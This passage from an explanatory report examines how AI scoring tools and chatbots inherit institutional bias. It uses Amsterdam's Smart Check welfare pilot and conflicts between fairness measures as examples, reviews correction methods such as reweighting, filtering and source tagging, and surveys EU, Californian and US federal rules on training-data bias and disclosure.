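After weighting, half of each group counts as investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of error. The city changed its weights in these directions, though it may have used a different formula. The method treats the whole recorded difference between the groups as bias, so it will overcorrect if part of the difference is real.

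In tests, reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms used by government, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened a gap that the city hadn't checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

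The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Smart Check led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding errors. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

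It isn't clear why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging people too low because cases worth investigating were so common in the training data. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it wrongly flagged women more than men. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations. Investigators also decided which flags were wrong, so any bias they had would have affected the measurements.

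Chance could also account for some of the reversal. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it had wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The pilot is good evidence that passing a fairness test before launch doesn't guarantee fairness in use. It is weaker evidence against reweighting in general, because it covers one model over three months. Bias also remained in Amsterdam's welfare system after the pilot ended, since the city went back to relying on caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

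### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam had to choose one of several measures of fairness, and they didn't agree. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
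| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Most of these measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

A developer usually can't satisfy all of these measures at once if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with real errors. Suppose a model is equally good for two groups in two ways: 60% of its flags are correct, and it misses 30% of the real errors. The base rate is 30% in group A and 15% in group B:

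| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with real errors | 300 | 150 |
| Real errors that the model flags | 210 | 105 |
| People flagged | 350 | 175 |
| People wrongly flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Share wrongly flagged among people without errors | 140/700 = 20% | 70/850 = 8.2% |

An honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B. The general formula is

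false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

where *b* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flags that are correct and *m* is the share of real errors that the model misses. If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *b* isn't, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never finds an error. The developer could reduce group A's rate to 8.2% by flagging fewer people in that group, but the model would then miss more of the group's real errors.

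Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting narrowed one gap and widened another, and said that such a result is mathematically guaranteed. That claim is slightly too strong, because the formula shows only that a developer can't equalise every measure. A more accurate model could still reduce several gaps at once.

The base rates also come from records that may be biased. Suppose caseworkers are stricter with group A, and half of its 300 recorded errors are slips that they would have overlooked in group B. By group B's standard, both groups have a base rate of 15%. If the model flagged these slips at the same rate as the other errors, only 105 of its 350 flags in group A would be correct by that standard, or 30% rather than 60%. The model would appear equally reliable for both groups but be only half as reliable for group A.

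### Filtering and rebalancing text

A chatbot's developer can change how much of the training data comes from each source, though there is no single label to change. In the earlier example of a flood, a ministry supplied 25% of the documents about its own response, and 54% of all the documents were favourable. If the developer limited the ministry to 10% of the documents, the favourable share would fall to about 46%. Removing the ministry's documents altogether would lower the share to 40%, but would also remove the ministry's rainfall figures and evacuation routes.

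It is hard to find all of an institution's text. By Waight and colleagues' figures, blocking known government and news sites would cut the share of Chinese documents that match state-coordinated media only from 1.64% to about 1.44%. A developer who searched for the state's wording instead would find more of these documents, but could also delete critical articles that quote officials at length.

Filtering individual words could reduce this problem, because the developer could ignore the quotation and train on the rest of the article. Rathi and Radford (2026) used this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to remove medical knowledge from models. It removed as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computing to do as well on medical text as unfiltered ones. But the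 experiment didn't concern bias, and a classifier can probably recognise medical text much more easily than a slanted account of a flood.

Some filters make a corpus less balanced. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models, tested the filters they described, and found that filters that removed harmful text also made groups vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the data. A later audit by Stranisci and colleagues looked at sentences that mentioned Central Americans and that at least one filter had flagged. A widely used list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of them, while two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Replacing the word list with a classifier would keep far more of this text, though it might also let in more pornography.

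Developers of very large models may be able to filter their training data less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) found that large models, if trained for long enough, can benefit from text that developers usually consider poor. Looser filters would admit more writing from people who don't sound like officials or journalists, but also more falsehoods. The paper didn't test the effect on bias.

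Ceron and colleagues compared pretraining corpora whose developers had used different methods, and found that the corpora leaned much the same way politically. Ordinary filtering and selection therefore seem unlikely to remove a political lean by accident, and a developer who wants a different balance will probably have to aim for it.

One way to do this is to repeat the under-represented sources. If censors had deleted 30 of the 45 critical documents about the flood, repeating the remaining 15 three times would restore the original proportion of criticism. But it wouldn't restore any facts that appeared only in the deleted documents, and it would make the model more likely to memorise the remaining documents. Translating foreign reporting could add missing facts, but it could also add the outlook of foreign institutions.

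### Tagging documents with their source

Instead of removing an institution's text, a developer can label it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the idea with a formula for how an ordinary model predicts the next word:

P(word | text) = Σ P(word | text, source) × P(source | text)

This is the same weighted sum, with weights that depend on the model's estimate of where the text came from. If someone supplies the source, the model doesn't have to estimate it. In the flood example, an ideal model would give favourable answers 95% of the time when told to write like the ministry and 40% of the time when told to write like everyone else.

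The best-known version is MeCo, which Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put each document's web address before its text, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Without this last step, a model averaged 50.3% across ten standard tests when asked questions without addresses, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

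MeCo scored 56.7%, which an ordinary model matched only when trained on 50% more text. The tags also gave users some control over the model. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model less likely to produce toxic text.

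These experiments tested efficiency, general knowledge and toxicity, not institutional bias. The closest test of bias is in *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which covers questions whose correct answers differ by country. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. The researchers trained models on English-language news with and without tags for the web address, country and continent. They asked each model the same question for two countries and checked whether its preferred answer changed correctly.

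When the prompt included the country, models with 1 billion parameters switched correctly in 7.8% of cases if trained with tags and 6.0% if trained without them. With 3 billion parameters, the rates were 24.1% and 21.4%. These gains are small, and most of the benefit of tagging seemed to come from the web address alone. When the researchers left a continent out of the training data, tags couldn't make up for the missing text.

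So tagging has shown some promise against coverage bias, but these experiments leave open whether it reduces a slant towards an institution. There are also two reasons to expect trouble:

- People often ask chatbots short questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that models trained with tags were worse at working out what kind of text they were dealing with when the prompt was short.
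- A web address shows who published a page, not who wrote the words. If a machinery company's site reprints a passage from a government script, the tag will attribute the passage to the company.

Even with perfect tags, someone has to decide which source the chatbot should write like when the user doesn't specify one.

### Correcting the answers

Developers can also try to remove a slant after pretraining by rewarding a model for even-handed answers. For example, they can train it to treat matching requests alike, such as requests to argue for and against a policy. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies this to politics and cites a test of political even-handedness that Anthropic released in 2025.

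However, a model can be consistent across languages and still be biased. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China strongly favoured the government in both Chinese and English. Training a model to be consistent could just as easily bring its English answers closer to its Chinese ones as the reverse.

Correcting the bias by the right amount is also hard. In the flood example, the favourable share was 73% in the national language and about 40% in a language where the ministry publishes almost nothing. Lowering 73% to 40% means subtracting 1.4 from the log-odds. If the developer made the same correction in both languages, the favourable share in the second would fall from 40% to 14%. So the developer has to measure the slant separately for each language, and probably for each subject.

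Independent tests suggest that companies have had mixed success in correcting inherited bias. Nine models from 2026 were still more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, although GPT-5.2 gave consistent answers about Taiwan. Post-training can also make a slant stronger. Ceron and colleagues found that training on example replies strengthened OLMo 2's political leanings on five of eight issues, and preference training did so on three.

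Translating every question into English before answering it would hide the language gap without removing its cause. It would also make English-language institutions the standard for everyone, and chatbots would probably give American vaccination schedules to even more parents in other countries.

Looking up documents works better when information is missing or outdated, as it did for German laws that had changed. For disputed questions, developers can have the chatbot consult several sources, but these may all repeat the same press release. Since models can count repeated text as agreement between sources, the software should remove duplicates before the model sees the documents.

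The model may also favour certain publishers even when told not to, as Khan and colleagues found. A developer could hide the publishers' names while the model chooses articles, then show the names to the user. But hiding them would make it harder for the model to avoid unreliable publishers.

Showing the source takes little effort and lets users judge it for themselves, but a link shows only which page the chatbot found. If the model has already learned to describe the ministry's response as "swift and effective", it may summarise even a neutral page in the ministry's terms.

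### Who decides what counts as neutral?

The main objection to correcting inherited bias is that it replaces the institution's judgement with the developer's. An elected government has some claim to speak for its citizens, which a software company in another country lacks. If the company's idea of neutrality is wrong, the mistake will affect the chatbot's users in every country.

Developers can't avoid making such judgements, because leaving the data alone is also a choice. A software manufacturer chose to predict cost instead of illness, and OpenAI chose to repeat Wikipedia several times during GPT-3's training. But this doesn't show that a developer's second choice will be better than its first.

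A stronger reply is that some corrections depend little on the developer's opinions. If blood tests show that patients with the same score aren't equally ill, the score is wrong whatever the developer thinks about race. A chatbot that states an outdated version of a law is also wrong regardless of the developer's views. The objection is much stronger when the bias is a slant, because no measurement can settle how warmly a chatbot should describe a government.

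The people affected could help make choices about values. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included people on benefits and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the model, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

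Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't instead build a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. Reweighting can't address that question, because it changes whom the model flags but not the purpose of flagging them.

Developers can avoid some of these choices by having the chatbot attribute opinions instead of adopting them. A chatbot could report what the ministry says about the flood, what residents say and what the official inquiry found. The developer still has to decide whose views to include, but users can at least see whose views they are.

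## What does the law require of those who train AI advisors?

As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the European Union or the United States requires a chatbot's developer to check whether its training text favours an institution. The EU and California require companies to publish a summary of that text, but the summaries published so far rarely identify the institutions that wrote it. The EU will also require developers of some scoring tools to examine their data for bias, starting in December 2027.

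### The EU's rule on biased data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. These include some medical software and programs that help decide who gets welfare benefits, assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or predict whether a person will commit a crime. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it for advice. The Act's policing categories cover predictions about people, so software that only ranks places, as PredPol's did, probably falls outside them.

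Article 10 of the Act covers training data. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must address where their data came from, why it was originally collected, and what it is "supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine it for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct any they find.

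Under this rule, the manufacturer of the care-management software would have had to state that it was using cost to represent the need for care, which would have given someone a chance to object. But Article 10 doesn't limit how large a gap between groups can be. It also probably doesn't cover a slant towards an institution's own view, unless the slant leads to one of the listed harms.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline. The new dates are:

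| System | When Article 10 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as welfare, credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are part of regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the rules start |

A private lender could therefore install a credit model in November 2027 and never have to comply, as long as it made no significant change to the design. Retraining the same design on newer records may not count as such a change.

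### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A developer usually has to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, but EU privacy law normally forbids processing this information. The AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use such systems, and to the developers and users of other AI.

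artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an unofficial copy of the provision, gives the conditions. The organisation must be unable to do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access, record why it needed the information, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It also can't let other parties see the data. An outside auditor would therefore probably have to send its tests to the organisation, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam, rather than run them itself.

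For everyone except developers of high-risk systems, Article 4a is only a permission. A welfare office that suspects its software is unfair to an ethnic minority may use sensitive data to check, but this article doesn't require it to.

### What chatbot companies must publish in the EU

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used in pretraining and post-training. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

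The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. A company must list the top 10% of domain names from which its own crawler collected text, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. Companies must also name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given medium, such as text. For material licensed from publishers, they need only disclose that licences exist and which media the licences cover.

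The Commission doesn't require companies to disclose much of what determines a source's influence, such as how they mixed their sources or how often they repeated each one. Companies report the total amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. They also don't have to describe the filters they used to improve a model's abilities, or the pages a chatbot looks up while answering.

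The Commission says it did this to protect trade secrets. It also says the summaries could help companies that build on these models judge how diverse the training data is. But the template is more useful to copyright owners than to people worried about bias, who need to know how much a company took. A publisher mainly wants to know whether the company took its work at all.

### Would a summary reveal state-coordinated media?

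A complete summary might show that a company had crawled an official website. A company that had crawled 20 million domains would have to list 2 million of them, almost certainly including Xinhua's.

However, a company that got Xinhua's articles from Common Crawl wouldn't have to list Xinhua's site. The Commission treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the company only has to name Common Crawl. This is a large gap, given how many developers rely on Common Crawl.

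Even a full list of websites would not reveal most of the state's wording, since Waight and colleagues found it mainly outside known government and news sites. A summary would list those pages, if at all, under names such as a machinery manufacturer's. An auditor would need the text itself to find the wording, or at least the exact Common Crawl releases, since anyone can search them.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found in August that no company had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used well-known datasets like Common Crawl but didn't say which version.

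xAI's summary for one of its models is a good example. Where the template calls for domain names, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives types of site, including academic repositories, patent databases and government resources. It describes the pages collected between January 2024 and June 2026 as coming from "educational, scientific, technical, government, institutional, and general-interest sources", which excludes almost nothing. A reader can't tell whether "government" means an American court or a Chinese ministry. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, points out that xAI chose the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and that these bands often group very different models together.

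More companies have published since August. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one. It grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
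| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The grades reflect the group's reading of the rules, and the AI Office may be more lenient. But the gap between Pleias, which trains on openly licensed text, and the biggest companies suggests that developers can write detailed summaries, at least when they have little to fear from copyright owners.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says the summary must address at least 12 topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) says these include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law doesn't cover models that only produce risk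 scores. A developer could probably satisfy the requirement on sources by naming datasets, without identifying the institutions whose data they contain.

xAI sued to block the law. In Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". California replies that the law only makes companies give consumers facts that help them choose between products, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from a group that supports the law, expected the appeal court to rule before the end of the year.

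xAI's argument is stronger for the way a company mixes and filters its data than for the names of public websites. Unfortunately, the mix is also what an auditor of bias would most like to see.

### The US government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

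In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo telling agencies how to apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include the principles, and an agency can end the contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it. The Department of Energy (2026) added the principles to its contracting policy in May.

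The neutrality principle may not apply to inherited bias because of the word "intentionally". A developer whose model picked up a government's outlook from the web hasn't intentionally encoded anything. The truth-seeking principle could cover this bias, but only if the model's answers are inaccurate or lack objectivity.

Sellers must provide a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. None of these has to identify whose text the model learned from. Agencies may ask for more, including results from pairs of political prompts, comparisons between languages, and details of any training done abroad. An agency that asked for the language comparisons could well discover the sort of gap Waight and colleagues found.

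### The FTC's proposal on "distortion"

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement that would apply a similar idea to companies that sell AI to the public (FTC, 2026). Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the proposed statement, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers to pursue an undisclosed ideological goal. The FTC took comments until 31 July.

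The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says a company may be able to avoid the problem by telling users about its aims. The more the steering departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice must be. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that such a statement isn't a rule and creates no new legal duties by itself. The statement shows how the FTC intends to use powers it already has.

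The proposal is about steering, so it also poorly fits bias that nobody introduced on purpose. But deception under Section 5 doesn't depend on intent. A company that advertised its chatbot as neutral after finding a slant in its own tests might be taking a legal risk even without the new statement.

### Discrimination law and scoring tools

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 10, so people harmed by a biased score mostly have to rely on general discrimination law. Employers may not treat applicants differently because of race. A neutral-looking test can also be illegal if it screens out one racial group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. The employer can defend the test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally good alternative that does less harm.

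Disparate-impact law suits models trained on institutional records, because it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Job applicants can still sue, because the order didn't repeal the employment statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under the main law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes, so patients passed over by the care-management software might have had no case under that law.

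Colorado passed an AI law that would have required developers and users of scoring tools to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by those tools. In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one focused on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

### When is a correction a distortion?

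The FTC singled out Colorado's law as one that pressures companies to alter their models' output for ideological reasons. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would consider it deceptive to steer a model's output without telling consumers, even if the company was trying to comply with anti-discrimination law. A developer that closes a gap between groups to satisfy one regulator could therefore face action from another.

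Suppose a credit model predicts that 8% of applicants in group A and 12% in group B will default, and the developer adjusts the scores until both groups average 10%. If the original predictions were right, the new scores are wrong for both groups, and a lender who expected the scores to predict default has reason to complain. But if the true rate is 10% in each group, and the records differ only because the bank recorded group B's late payments more strictly, the adjustment makes the scores accurate.

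The two kinds of rule needn't conflict when someone can measure the truth independently, as researchers did with the care-management software. They do conflict when the difference between groups is accurate but a law still requires a smaller one, or when nobody knows whether the difference is accurate. Reweighting past cases, as Amsterdam did, can create this conflict.

Supporters of the FTC's approach can fairly say that users can't see how a company has steered its model, and that a company with good reasons for steering it can disclose them. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Supporters can also fairly say that one state shouldn't be able to change the answers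 people get everywhere else.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. It argues that the First Amendment doesn't allow the government to decide which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the FTC can't override state laws that Congress has left alone. It also thinks the statement is so vague that officials could use it to threaten companies whose answers they dislike.

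EFF's worry about vagueness seems justified, particularly for political questions. The order behind the FTC's statement refers to state laws that alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models, which implies that models are truthful until someone alters them. But a model that predicts text starts with whatever mix of views its training data contained. The FTC could check whether a risk score's predictions came true, but it has no such test for political slant.

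The EU starts from the opposite position. The Omnibus describes correcting bias as a "substantial public interest" because a biased score can keep people from public services. This reasoning is persuasive for welfare and credit, but the regulation gives developers little help in deciding when a difference recorded in the data is a bias. A company that sells in both markets may also have to explain its corrections to US agencies, since Vought's memo lets them ask about any changes made to comply with another government's rules.

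### Who is responsible?

Most of the duties fall on developers, and very few on the institutions whose records and texts they use:

| Type of advisor | Developer | Organisation using it | Institution supplying the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk scoring tool (December 2027 at the earliest) | Examine training data and correct bias | Check the data it feeds in; in some cases, assess the effects on people's rights | No general duty under the AI Act |
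| EU, general chatbot | Publish a training summary | No duty about training data | None |
| US, scoring tool | Few specific duties | Obey discrimination law | None specific to AI |
| US, general chatbot | Publish a summary in California; meet federal contract terms | Federal agencies must put the principles in contracts | None |

One organisation can have several of these roles. Amsterdam supplied the records for Smart Check, had the model built and used it, so under the AI Act it would have had a developer's duties as well as a user's. The FTC's theory could also make more organisations responsible. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that the theory would create risks for companies that build on somebody else's model and for customers that fine-tune one.

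Responsibility is least clear when an organisation adapts a general chatbot for a high-risk use. A welfare office that turned one into a tool for assessing claims would count as the tool's developer under EU law. The Omnibus requires the company that made the chatbot to give the office documentation, warnings about known faults and access for testing. But the company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be used for high-risk purposes. The office would then be responsible for a model without having seen the text it was trained on.

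An institution that only supplies data has far fewer legal duties. Companies that provide models, tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its developer on what information and help they will provide. The regulation's list doesn't mention data, so a hospital that only hands over its records probably has no duty under this rule to warn that they leave out most patients' race. Privacy law limits whether the hospital may share the records but doesn't require it to check whether they would produce a fair model. The developer can ask for a warning about missing data in the contract.

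Most of the text that chatbots learn from comes with no contract. A newspaper that prints an article that a government wrote has no legal duty to the users of a foreign chatbot, and the company that crawls the article doesn't have to find out who wrote it.
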